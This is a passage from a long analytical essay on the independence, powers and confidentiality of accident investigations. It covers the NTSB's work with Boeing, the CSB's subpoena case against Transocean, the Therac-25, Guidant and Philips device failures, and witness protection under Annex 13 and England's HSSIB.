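The NTSB's long inquiry into the Boeing 737's rudder offers evidence both for and against relying on a manufacturer's help. Boeing's engineers worked out from test data how a jammed valve could reverse the rudder, a finding that hurt the company. Boeing then argued that the evidence was too weak to name this as the cause. A panel of outside experts, not a party to the investigation, had suggested the temperature tests that produced the data. In the inquiry into TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 whose fuel tank exploded in 1996, Boeing did not give the NTSB its 1980 study of overheating in the fuel tanks of military 747s until 1999. The delay may not have been deliberate, but investigators cannot request a study if they do not know it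 exists.

Defenders of the system say that the parties watch each other. A pilots' union will object if a manufacturer tries to blame the crew, and the airline has reason to look for a faulty part. They add that a manufacturer present when investigators find a defect can warn its other customers at once. The first argument works well for disputes about the crew but less well for disputes about design, because the other parties may know no more than the NTSB about how a valve works inside.

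Lebow and colleagues recommended keeping the party system but strengthening it. They wanted the NTSB to make more use of independent experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories, and to improve its staffing and training. In testimony to Congress, Cynthia Lebow, who directed the study, had said that NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week on average, compared with 42 in the industry. Overworked investigators are more likely to accept a party's help without checking it.

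The NTSB opened its own training centre in 2003 and rewrote its investigation rules in 2017. On the current form, each party representative certifies that they are taking part to assist the safety investigation and not to prepare for a lawsuit. They also agree that, once the NTSB lifts its restrictions, their organisation will not claim in court that information it received through the investigation is privileged. This limits the head start that a company gets over the families suing it, but the conflict of interest will last as long as the agency needs the manufacturers' engineers.

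### Transocean's challenge to the CSB

The CSB's investigation of the Deepwater Horizon disaster showed how long a company can resist subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify.

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. Eleven workers died, and the rig sank two days later. The well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Several bodies investigated, including a presidential commission and a joint team from the Coast Guard and the Interior Department. The CSB also investigated, at the request of a House committee.

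Between November 2010 and April 2011, the CSB sent Transocean five subpoenas. They covered everything the company's internal investigators had collected and everything the company had given the joint federal team. Transocean handed over some of this material. In October 2011 it said it would not comply, and the government went to court.

Transocean argued that the CSB had no authority over the accident because the law bars the board from investigating "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate". In *United States of America vs. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected this argument because the CSB was investigating the gas release and explosion that came before the spill. Under Transocean's reading, neither safety board could have investigated, since the NTSB had no authority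 over an accident that happened outside US territorial waters, involved a rig registered in the Marshall Islands and had nothing to do with transport.

The company appealed and asked to withhold the documents in the meantime. In July 2013 three Fifth Circuit judges refused that request in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated* (2013). They noted that Transocean claimed no privacy interest in the documents, and called it "remarkable" that the company had resisted for about 31 months. Transocean also said that other agencies already had the information, but the lower court had found that some of the documents had not gone to any of them.

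In September 2014 the appeal court upheld the CSB's authority by two votes to one, according to the board's *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso* (Moure-Eraso, 2014). The CSB may investigate only releases from a "stationary source", and Transocean argued that a rig with its own engines was not stationary. Reavley (2014), in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, answered that the whole purpose of the rig's thrusters during drilling was to keep it still. The full court then voted nine to six against rehearing the case (Metroforensics, 2015).

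The CSB's chairman had said the documents were needed to establish the role of human and organisational factors, according to Safety+Health's *Transocean must provide Deepwater Horizon documents to CSB, court rules*. The board published its volume on those factors in April 2016, six years after the explosion and more than four years after the joint federal team finished. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that both companies had safety policies stricter than the regulations but had not applied them at Macondo. For example, BP had developed a better system for managing major risks after the Texas City explosion but had not used it at the well.

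Transocean's resistance does not explain the whole delay. The CSB was slow in other investigations too, and it still needed well over two years after the court ordered the company to hand over the documents. Many of the internal documents it cites in the 2016 volume had become public through the civil trial over the spill, in which the victims' lawyers could also demand evidence.

### What the CSB added about the blowout preventer

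The CSB's main technical findings concern the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that stood more than five storeys tall on the seabed and should have sealed the well. These findings came from physical evidence and tests, and the subpoenas contributed little to them.

The device's last defence was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. An automatic system was supposed to close the blades if an explosion severed the rig's power, communications and hydraulic lines. It had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, so that one could work if the other failed.

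Both pods were faulty. Incorrect wiring in the blue pod had drained a battery and disabled the pod. In the yellow pod, somebody had wired a valve so that its two electric coils worked against each other, which should have kept it shut. But a second battery had run down and probably disabled one of the coils, so the other could open the valve. In September 2012 the CSB tested a valve of the same type to see how it would behave with this wiring, and concluded that the two faults in the yellow pod had cancelled each other out and that the blades had probably closed on the night of the explosion. Earlier investigators had thought it more likely that the blades closed two days later, when a robot triggered them.

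The blades failed to seal the well because the pipe had bent out of their reach. Minutes before the explosion, the crew had closed other valves around the pipe, which briefly stopped the flow and raised the pressure inside the pipe far above that outside. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the outer side of a curve has a slightly larger area than the inner side, so high internal pressure pushes harder on the outer side and bends the pipe further. Engineers call this effective compression. The blades then punctured the pipe, and the flow resumed.

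This finding mattered to other rigs because a crew could cause the same bending by taking the correct action. U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigators warned in *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) that the hazard could affect companies that maintained their equipment well.

An engineering firm working for Transocean suggested effective compression before the CSB did, but Transocean left the idea out of its own report. The CSB had an advantage partly because most other inquiries had published before the last round of tests on the blowout preventer was complete. The board also obtained the results, which were not public, and interviewed people about the work, even though a court had excluded it from that round.

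Even so, the physical evidence was not in its original state. While the well was still leaking, crews had raised both pods, repaired them and put them back to help stop the flow. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) also could not rule out that the weight of the pipe above had caused the bending. It needed data on how firmly the closed valves gripped the pipe, which neither BP nor Cameron, the manufacturer, supplied. The CSB's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) openly describes these limits, which are normal even for investigators with the highest grades of access.

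### When legal powers matter

Investigators with strong powers rarely have to use them, because a company that expects to lose in court gains little by refusing to cooperate. BP probably recognised this after Texas City. These powers also let investigators discipline a company without losing access to its evidence. When the NTSB stopped giving Boeing information about flight 1282 in June 2024, it pointed out that it could still subpoena any records it needed.

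This works only if the company believes that the power applies. Transocean plausibly argued that it did not, and although the argument failed, it caused years of delay. A law that clearly states which accidents an investigator covers may therefore be more useful than one that grants stronger powers over an uncertain set of accidents.

Subpoenas are most useful for finding organisational causes. Engineers can often reconstruct a physical failure from data and tests, as they did with the Chernobyl control rods, but no test will reveal a warning that somebody filed and ignored. The Kemeny Commission used its powers to trace such a warning within six months. Nobody could compel the Soviet designers to produce the warning they had on file, and it did not appear until 1991.

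Investigators without such powers can at least publish a list of what they asked for and did not get. INSAG-1 warned in general terms that some details might be wrong, which gave readers no particular reason to doubt its account of the control rods. The CSB named BP and Cameron and described the data it did not get, so readers know which of its conclusions is least certain.

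## Medical devices, where the manufacturer usually investigates

A medical device maker that investigates its own product already has the design files, the complaints from different hospitals and often the failed device, while outside investigators often struggle to get evidence from a company. But the maker also has a commercial interest in what the investigation finds. Device cases therefore help to show how far good access to evidence can make up for a lack of independence.

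### From the first report to an explanation

Suppose a patient dies and the hospital suspects a fault in the patient's implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart back into a normal rhythm. In the United States, Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the hospital to tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital has to tell only the manufacturer, or the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device.

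The manufacturer then has its own duty to report, set out in the section headed *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*. The duty begins when the company learns of the event from any source, including a patient or a journal article. It also covers a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

In the European Union, the equivalent rules are in Articles 87 to 89 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the national regulator, along with any statistically significant rise in less serious ones. Such a rise may reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

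| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital reports a death or serious injury | 10 working days | EU law encourages reports; some countries require them |
| Manufacturer reports | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection or the FDA asks | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Manufacturer investigates the cause | Must investigate each event; no fixed deadline | Must investigate "without delay"; no fixed deadline |
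| Regulator's powers | Demand more information, inspect the factory, order a recall | Demand documents, monitor or intervene in the manufacturer's investigation, start its own |

In both systems, the manufacturer normally examines the device. Under Article 89, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, the company may not alter the device in a way that could affect later tests until it has told the regulator. But the company may never get the device back. In their review of a defibrillator maker, *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation*, Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues (2006) noted that an implant belongs to the patient and that doctors often learn of a death only after the burial.

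No standing body routinely investigates device failures as the NTSB investigates air accidents, although England's health safety investigator examines selected incidents in health care. FDA inspectors visit factories mainly to check whether companies follow the rules on quality and reporting. The number of reports makes it hard for a regulator to do much more. In 2006 the FDA was receiving about 180,000 a year, most of them about minor problems or events not caused by a device fault.

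### Six overdoses from the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of the patients died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, pieced together from lawsuits, letters and government files.

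The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a metal target, using a beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A filter then evened out and greatly weakened the X-rays. A turntable held the target, the filter and the equipment for electron treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient at close to full strength. Earlier models had mechanical locks and separate circuits to prevent this, but AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

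| Overdose | What the hospital had | What AECL had | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | The patient's burns, but no printout of the treatment | A question from the hospital's physicist, then a lawsuit in November | AECL said the suspected fault was impossible; nobody investigated |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | The machine and its error message | The machine, its design and its software | A faulty switch on the turntable |
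| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | A striped burn; staff had thrown away the trays that might have matched it | News of the two earlier cases | "Cause unknown" |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | An error code that the manual did not explain | A day of tests on the machine | Possibly an electric shock, which outside engineers ruled out |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | The machine and an operator who remembered her keystrokes | The software | A software error |
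| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | Film that staff had left under the patient by mistake | The software and the hospital's film tests | A different software error |

AECL's first explanation was probably wrong. After the Hamilton overdose, its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they found that if one small switch failed, the computer could misread the turntable's position. They changed the switches and the related software. AECL told hospitals that, according to its analysis, the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause.

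That claim affected the next inquiry, at Yakima, where a patient developed a striped burn. The hospital's physicist did not believe the machine was responsible, partly because of AECL's figure, but the hospital asked the company anyway. AECL replied that an overdose was impossible and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident and received notice of the Marietta lawsuit, and the hospital had no other way to learn about either.

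### How a hospital physicist found the fault

On 21 March 1986, a man in Tyler was due to receive 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose) and probably received between 16,500 and 25,000. Two AECL engineers could not reproduce the error. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, later said they had told him they knew of no other overdoses. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April, and four days later the machine gave a second patient a fatal dose.

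Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the treatment with the operator. She had typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electrons, as she often did. After many attempts they got the same error code, and found that the error depended on how fast she made the correction. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him he had to type quickly.

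AECL then worked out what had happened in the code. After the operator entered a treatment, the computer spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that steered the beam, but checked for corrections only at the start. If she changed X-rays to electrons a few seconds later, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam at X-ray strength.

The FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986 and demanded a plan to correct it. The agency repeatedly sent back AECL's proposals, asking for a proper test plan and better software documentation. Meanwhile, hospitals kept treating patients with the machine, using a temporary fix that disabled the key for moving the cursor up. In January 1987, the machine at Yakima overdosed a second patient.

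This time the fault was in a counter. The program checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. During set-up the program kept adding one to the counter, which could go no higher than 255, so every 256th step returned it to zero. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped the check. The beam could then come on with the turntable in the position for lining up the patient, with neither the target nor the filter in the beam's path.

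AECL found this error and warned hospitals within nine days, much faster than before. However, one of its managers told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler, which nobody had installed yet, would have prevented the overdose.

### Causes that outsiders could and could not reach

Outsiders had proposed some of the right remedies without seeing the code. In September 1985 a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator also asked for one, and asked that the machine shut down fully after certain errors so that operators could not resume treatment by pressing a single key. AECL did not fit the device until after the second Yakima overdose, when it also added a circuit that could cut off the beam without relying on the software. The device might well have prevented that overdose, though probably not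 the two at Tyler, where the turntable had moved to the position the operator asked for.

The University of Chicago's older Therac-20 had the same editing error in its software as the Therac-25 in Tyler, which was designed to rely on software for protection. When students typed in unusual ways, the Therac-20 blew fuses, but its separate circuits kept the beam off. The software error was therefore the proximate cause of the Tyler deaths, while the lack of hardware protection was much closer to a root cause.

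Leveson and Turner also found that a single programmer had written the software over several years, with little documentation. AECL had left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It estimated the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

They could not find out why AECL's managers had accepted this. As Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so detailed information about the company's management and quality control was unavailable. Lawyers in one case tried to question the programmer, but the two sides settled first. The FDA could have pursued these questions, but it focused on whether AECL's repairs would work.

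### The Guidant defibrillators

Twenty years later, another manufacturer correctly diagnosed a fault but did not tell doctors. In March 2005 a 21-year-old student with a Guidant defibrillator died while mountain biking. The device, a Ventak Prizm 2 DR, had short-circuited. Guidant had known about the flaw since 2002 and changed its manufacturing twice that year to fix it. But it did not recall the older units, and surgeons implanted about 4,000 more of them, including 1,300 that Guidant shipped from its own stock. Doctors and patients learned of the problem in May 2005, when the New York Times was about to report it.

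Guidant announced an independent panel the following month. Its 12 members, led by the cardiologist Robert Myerburg, included experts in heart rhythm, statistics, ethics and regulation. Guidant asked them to assess how it monitored devices after sale and how it told doctors about faults, and to recommend improvements. It did not ask them to establish whether anyone had broken the law. They met from August 2005 to February 2006 and reported in March.

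The panel chose whom to interview, and Guidant made everyone it chose available. Members visited the defibrillator division in Minnesota and could request any document relevant to their task. But they had no power to compel anyone and did not check whether the documents were complete or authentic.

Myerburg and colleagues still found serious organisational causes. Engineers made most decisions about risk, with little advice from doctors, and the division's chief medical officer did not know about the short circuits while two committees were discussing them. At times, only one of the three engineering posts responsible for reviewing defibrillator failures was filled.

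Guidant also judged a dangerous fault partly by how often the device failed overall. Its 2005 standard for this family of defibrillators allowed 0.065% to fail each month over five years. Guidant calculated the share still working as *R* = e^(−λ*T*), where λ is the monthly failure rate and *T* the number of months. With λ = 0.00065 and *T* = 60, about 96% would still work after five years, so the standard allowed nearly 4% to fail for reasons other than normal battery wear. In June 2005, the month of its recall, the Prizm 2 DR was more reliable than even Guidant's stricter internal goal required. The panel recommended that such statistics never outweigh a preventable risk of death.

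Another model, the Contak Renewal, had a similar fault. In September 2004 a Guidant committee advised against shipping the units still in the factory but let hospitals keep implanting the ones they had. It had also proposed telling the sales force that "backorders are due to a manufacturing process/yield issue". The panel called the reasoning for the decisions on stock inconsistent.

The panel seems to have accepted too much when it stated in its report that Guidant had reported the defects to the FDA as the rules required. The Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems* describes the different outcome of a four-year criminal investigation. In 2010 the company admitted making a false statement to the FDA about the Prizm 2 DR and failing to notify the agency of a correction to the Renewal, according to IndustryWeek.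 A judge ordered Guidant to pay more than $296 million.

Comparing the two inquiries is useful, though they are not a perfect match. The prosecutors had far more time and could compel evidence, but they were also investigating a different question. The panel could explain Guidant's poor decisions because the company's own files documented them openly. It was much less well placed to discover that Guidant had misled a regulator.

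### The Philips breathing machines

The same problem arose on a much larger scale in June 2021, when Philips recalled millions of ventilators and sleep apnoea machines. Foam that muffled their noise could break down, and users could inhale the particles or gases.

FDA inspectors visited the company's Pennsylvania factory later that year. They found at least 14 tests, assessments or other records from 2016 to early 2021 showing that Philips knew of possible problems with the foam or with chemical emissions. Yet from 2011 to April 2021 the company sent the FDA only 30 reports that it linked to foam breakdown. By early 2024 the agency had received more than 116,000, including 561 that mentioned a death. These reports do not prove that the foam caused the harm, and publicity about a recall increases reporting, but the earlier figure was a poor guide to how often the foam was failing.

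Philips commissioned tests from outside laboratories and said the results showed that serious harm was unlikely. In October 2023 the FDA said the testing was not adequate to assess the risk and asked for more tests. In April 2024 a federal court approved an agreement that restricted U.S. sales of new Philips sleep machines until the company met the FDA's conditions. That month Philips also agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle injury claims, without admitting fault.

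### Three kinds of independence

An investigation can be independent in different ways. Structural independence depends on who appoints the investigators and whom they answer to. Financial independence depends on who pays them and what they could lose by reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Investigators have editorial independence if they decide what the report says and whether the public sees it.

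Guidant's panel was strongest on editorial independence. A Guidant representative and an outside lawyer for the company could check a late draft only for factual errors about regulation and procedure. The chief executive could suggest changes to a later draft, but the panel could reject them. However, the charter promised to publish the recommendations without promising to publish the full report, which would go to the chief executive and the board.

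The panel was partly independent in structure. The chief executive created it and approved its charter, but Myerburg had the final say over its members. Readers could not judge its financial independence because candidates disclosed their conflicts of interest in confidence to the chair and an outside lawyer.

Outside laboratories tested the Philips foam, but Philips commissioned the work and announced the results. The company therefore had a lot of influence over which questions the tests answered, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong. The FDA objected that the testing had not covered enough.

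Investigators who are independent in any of these ways still need access. Leveson and Turner could write what they liked about AECL, but they could not see how the company had managed its software. Hager had no access to the code either, but he succeeded because he had the machine, a witness and no reason to assume that an overdose was impossible.

### How well the case for manufacturers holds up

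The best argument for letting manufacturers investigate is that they know their products. They hold the designs and test results, employ the engineers who understand them, and can start work sooner than an outside team. Both older cases partly support this. AECL found the second software error in days, and Myerburg and colleagues judged that Guidant's technical methods for finding the root causes of malfunctions were adequate.

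But AECL's expertise helped very little until Hager showed its engineers what to look for. Until then, their confidence in the design led them to dismiss evidence from patients. Guidant's engineers found the physical fault, but the company then failed to act properly on this finding. The manufacturers were much better at explaining how a part failed than at questioning their own decisions.

Manufacturers can act quickly, but this only partly justifies letting them investigate, because a quick fix does not always protect patients. Guidant redesigned a part quickly, but patients kept receiving the old one. AECL's quick repair after the Hamilton accident probably did harm, because it persuaded the staff at Yakima that the machine was safe.

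Manufacturers will have to investigate most device failures because no public body could examine every report. Outside investigators are most needed when a fault may have killed someone, when similar injuries appear at different hospitals, or when the company cannot reproduce what happened. European regulators already have the power to open their own investigations in such cases. Like the NTSB, they could use the manufacturer's engineers but determine the cause of the failure themselves.

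An outside investigation would still depend on somebody reporting the early cases. By July 1985, two patients in different hospitals had suffered similar burns from a Therac-25, which should have been enough to bring in an outside investigator. But American hospitals were not required to report such injuries until Congress changed the law in 1990, and the FDA apparently did not hear about the Marietta patient until after the overdoses in Tyler.

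## Confidentiality and the right to publish

Guidant's engineers understood the flaw in its defibrillators about three years before doctors learned of it. Even a correct finding cannot protect people if the company keeps it to itself. Yet most accident investigators also keep some of what they learn confidential, and many believe their work depends on it.

People use "confidentiality" for three separate rules. Witness protection keeps what people tell investigators away from employers, police and courts. Confidentiality during an investigation stops participants from releasing evidence before the investigators are ready. A redaction right lets the investigated organisation remove information from the report, as OpenAI could with METR's report.

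| Rule | What stays private | Who decides | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness protection | Statements, cockpit recordings, medical details | The investigators or a court | Usually for good |
| Confidentiality during an investigation | Evidence and theories that nobody has finished checking | The investigators | Until they publish |
| Redaction right | Whatever the agreement lets the organisation remove | The investigated organisation | As long as it likes |

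Witness protection can help investigators find causes, because some evidence exists only in people's memories. A right to redact takes effect after investigators have done most of their work, so it mainly determines whether others can check the findings and learn from them.

### What Annex 13 protects

Annex 13 lists records that a country should normally use only for accident investigation. They include cockpit voice recordings, witnesses' statements to investigators, medical information and drafts of the final report. Investigators may publish only the parts of these records that they need for their analysis, and do not name the people involved in the accident.

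Each country designates an authority, often a court, that can release a protected record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the investigation and to future ones.

England's High Court had to make that judgement after a vintage jet crashed onto a busy road during the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people. Police wanted evidence from the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the British equivalent of the NTSB. Carl Macrae, a professor at the University of Nottingham, told MPs that the court refused because disclosure would discourage people from speaking to investigators, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *The work of NHS England* (2026). The court withheld the pilot's statements but released film from cameras in the cockpit. The distinction makes sense because a camera records the same pictures whether or not the pilot trusts the investigators.

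The United States gives witnesses less protection. The NTSB normally puts its interviews in a public file, although it can leave out names. It cannot publish audio from a cockpit voice recorder, only the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant.

American law relies more on limiting how people use the results. As with the CSB's conclusions, no part of an NTSB accident report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. Under the NTSB's own rules, this bar covers the board's conclusions, including the probable cause, but not its investigators' factual reports. NTSB staff may testify about what they observed but may not give an opinion on the cause. A passenger suing Boeing over flight 1282 could therefore use the metallurgists' description of the bolt holes, but would need other experts to interpret it. This makes lawsuits more expensive but doesn't withhold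 any information from the public.

### Boeing's briefing to journalists

The NTSB is much stricter while an investigation is open. Companies that take part need its express approval before they release anything from the investigation, even off the record. Until the board adopts its final report, only the agency's own staff may release information, and only facts they have verified.

Boeing broke these rules on 25 June 2024, when Elizabeth Lund, a senior vice president, briefed journalists about the door plug. Two days later, the NTSB (2024) told the company's chief executive in a letter that she had disclosed non-public information and speculated about the cause. Some of what she said was inaccurate or new to the NTSB, so the journalists may have learned some facts before the investigators did. It was the agency's second warning to Boeing that year.

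The NTSB also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the person who worked on the plug. This could have harmed the investigation, because workers who think investigators are looking for a culprit have good reason to keep quiet. In March, Homendy had told senators that attention to the names of front-line workers might discourage them from coming forward.

The NTSB considered expelling Boeing from the investigation. Instead, it cut off Boeing's access to the evidence it was gathering and barred the company from questioning other participants at the August hearing. It also informed the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing over an agreement that followed the 737 MAX crashes (NTSB, *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media*, 2024). Boeing apologised (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *NTSB sanctions Boeing over release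 of 737 MAX investigation details*, 2024).

The NTSB could punish Boeing, a much larger organisation, because it controlled access to investigation information that Boeing wanted. It made evidence public six weeks after Boeing's press briefing, when it questioned Boeing executive Elizabeth Lund at a public hearing and released interviews with factory workers. The main drawback of this kind of confidentiality is delay, which is hardest on victims' families, because investigators can still use urgent recommendations to warn anyone using the equipment.

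### Publishing disagreements

Companies and foreign governments often disagree with a draft report. Annex 13 gives the other countries involved, including those where the aircraft was designed and built, 60 days to comment. The country leading the investigation must then either change the report to reflect the substance of a comment or, if the commenting country wishes, attach the comment to it. The countries do not have to agree on a single account, and none of them can veto a finding.

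Ethiopia did not follow this procedure in its final report on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the second 737 MAX crash. The report that American investigators received on 27 December 2022 did not include their comments. The NTSB (2022) published the comments itself the same day, which it called an "unusual step".

The French agency, the BEA, had read the aircraft's recorders at Ethiopia's request. It also complained that the report had left out its comments (AVweb, *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*). In January 2023 it released its full list of observations (BEA, 2023).

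All three agencies agreed that MCAS, the automatic system that pushed the nose down, had contributed to the crash. The French investigators thought the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew's performance, particularly in the short period after a sensor broke and before MCAS activated. They believed airlines could learn something from studying this period that they would not learn from a repair to MCAS. The Americans also wanted more analysis of the pilots' actions. Later that month the NTSB (2023) disputed several other findings, including the claim that an electrical fault had caused the false sensor readings. It thought something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor and broken off its vane.

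The United States and Ethiopia both had an interest in the findings, since the United States had certified the aircraft and was home to its manufacturer, and the Ethiopian government owned the airline. France had no obvious reason to defend Boeing, a rival of Airbus, so the BEA's agreement makes the American criticism of the crew analysis harder to dismiss. The criticism does not excuse the design of MCAS, and neither agency suggested that it did.

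Pilots and engineers can compare Ethiopia's report with the American and French agencies' comments because the comments are public. Readers of INSAG's agreed 1986 report on Chernobyl had no dissenting account to compare it with. Annex 13 did not force Ethiopia to attach the comments, but they became public because the two agencies were free to publish them. An expert bound by a confidentiality agreement might not have been able to do so.

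### Safe space in English health care

England has tried to bring aviation's protection for witnesses into health care. Its Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which opened in its current form in October 2023, investigates risks to patients across the country but is not allowed to assign blame. Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, HSSIB investigators can enter hospitals, seize documents and equipment, and require people to answer questions unless an answer might incriminate them.

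In return for these powers, the Act creates a safe space, which means that HSSIB may not disclose the material it collects unless an exception applies. An employee who knowingly breaks this rule commits a crime. The MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, published by an organisation that defends doctors in legal cases, argues that doctors need this protection because HSSIB can compel them to cooperate.

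The Act also keeps HSSIB's reports out of most civil and criminal cases, employment tribunals and professional disciplinary hearings. The High Court can admit a report if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to investigations and to patient safety. HSSIB can publish protected material after a similar test. According to its *Sharing information*, HSSIB may also disclose material to address a serious and continuing safety risk or to help investigate a crime.

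An inquiry into mental health wards suggests how frank answers can help investigators find causes. National guidance told staff not to use checklists to predict whether a patient would self-harm, but HSSIB found them in use everywhere. Staff said that their computer system would not let them past the first screen until they ticked a risk box, and that they feared a coroner would ask why they had not assessed the risk. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, described the case to MPs (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*, 2026). An inspector could have found the computer problem by trying the software, but would have needed staff to admit their fear.

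### The objection from patients and families

Patients and bereaved families may never see the evidence that best explains what happened. *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, by Hodge Jones & Allen, a law firm that represents patients, describes a client who had asked HSSIB's predecessor for documents. The firm thought she had an arguable right to them before the Act, but said the Act had since cast a "cloak of secrecy" over investigations. Action against Medical Accidents, a patients' charity, had also opposed withholding such information from families.

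The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which investigates patients' complaints, made a related objection in *Health and Care Bill* (PHSO, 2022). It warned that it would need the High Court's permission to see safe-space evidence, the first such restriction in its 55-year history. It asked Parliament for an exemption but did not get one.

Hospitals won a further restriction, on coroners' access to the protected material. The government had planned to allow this access, but NHS Providers' *Sections 109-135; Schedules 13, 14 and 15* reports that ministers accepted an amendment to remove it. NHS Providers was arguing for its members, which are hospitals and other health services, but staff on the mental health wards had feared this kind of questioning.

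Defenders of the safe space reply that HSSIB does not replace anyone else's inquiry. Hospitals must still investigate their own incidents and have a separate legal duty to tell patients about serious harm. Police, regulators and lawyers can gather evidence themselves. Benneyworth added that patients also use the protection, because some worry that complaining will affect their care.

This answers much of the objection but not all of it. If a surgeon admits a mistake only to HSSIB, the family may never find out. But without the safe space, the surgeon might not have admitted it at all, and then neither the family nor other hospitals would have benefited. Whether to protect such admissions depends on how often protection persuades people to talk.

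HSSIB's practice of not naming hospitals is harder to defend. The Act stops HSSIB from naming individuals without their consent but does not ban naming organisations. Leaving out the hospital's name may encourage others to volunteer, but it also prevents patients from checking whether their hospital has fixed the problem.

### Does protection make people more candid?

The evidence is thin. Benneyworth told the Health and Social Care Committee that staff often say, "We tell you this, but we wouldn't tell a regulatory body". She also said that hospitals ask HSSIB to visit when it opens an investigation. She is well placed to know, but she runs the organisation whose powers were under discussion, and her statements are testimony rather than measurements.

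Patient Safety Learning's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) cites the health service's staff survey, in which nearly two-fifths of staff said they did not feel safe raising concerns. This finding is a good reason to offer protection, but it does not show whether protection works.

Denmark provides more direct evidence. A 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment when they reported mistakes. In the first year, reports rose from about 15 to more than 900. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so confidentiality cannot explain the whole increase. Reporting a near miss is also different from talking to an investigator after somebody has died.

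In the United States, NTSB investigators explain many accidents without promising to keep interviews secret. But a stronger guarantee might have persuaded someone at Boeing to say who had opened the door plug, although perhaps nobody interviewed knew.

Researchers could run a better test in England by comparing how often staff disclosed mistakes that did not appear in hospital records in two programmes, HSSIB's investigations and the maternity investigations begun by its predecessor. The maternity programme, which moved to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health regulator, in 2023, investigated harm to mothers and babies but did not offer staff a safe space. Researchers would have to allow for the different kinds of incident and for families' closer involvement in the maternity investigations.

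### The plan to move HSSIB into the regulator

In 2026 the government nearly moved the safe space into the regulator, the CQC. A review by Penny Dash had recommended in July 2025 that the CQC take over HSSIB's work, and the Health Bill, published in May 2026, would have abolished HSSIB as a separate organisation.

Health minister Karin Smyth argued in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026) that patients faced more than 70 channels for giving feedback and that HSSIB's isolation weakened its influence. The new unit would have kept the safe space, with limits on what the CQC's inspectors could see.

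The CQC itself doubted that this would work. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* reports that it feared holding information about "a potential risk to patient safety on which we cannot take action". One part of the CQC might have gone to court to obtain evidence that another part was legally bound to protect. Jeremy Hunt, the former health secretary who had set up HSSIB's predecessor, told the Health and Social Care Committee that a midwife might not trust the arrangement even if the law was sound. She could reasonably worry that an honest answer would lead the regulator to close her unit.

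The government dropped the plan in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). An updated fact sheet, DHSC's *Health Bill* (2026), confirmed that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status. Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026) reported that the bill had passed from the Commons to the Lords by mid-November. HSSIB therefore remains separate from the regulator. Many of HSSIB's supporters had worried as much about what staff would believe as about the wording of the law, which was sensible because the rule is meant to encourage people to speak.

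### Confidential reviews in the nuclear industry

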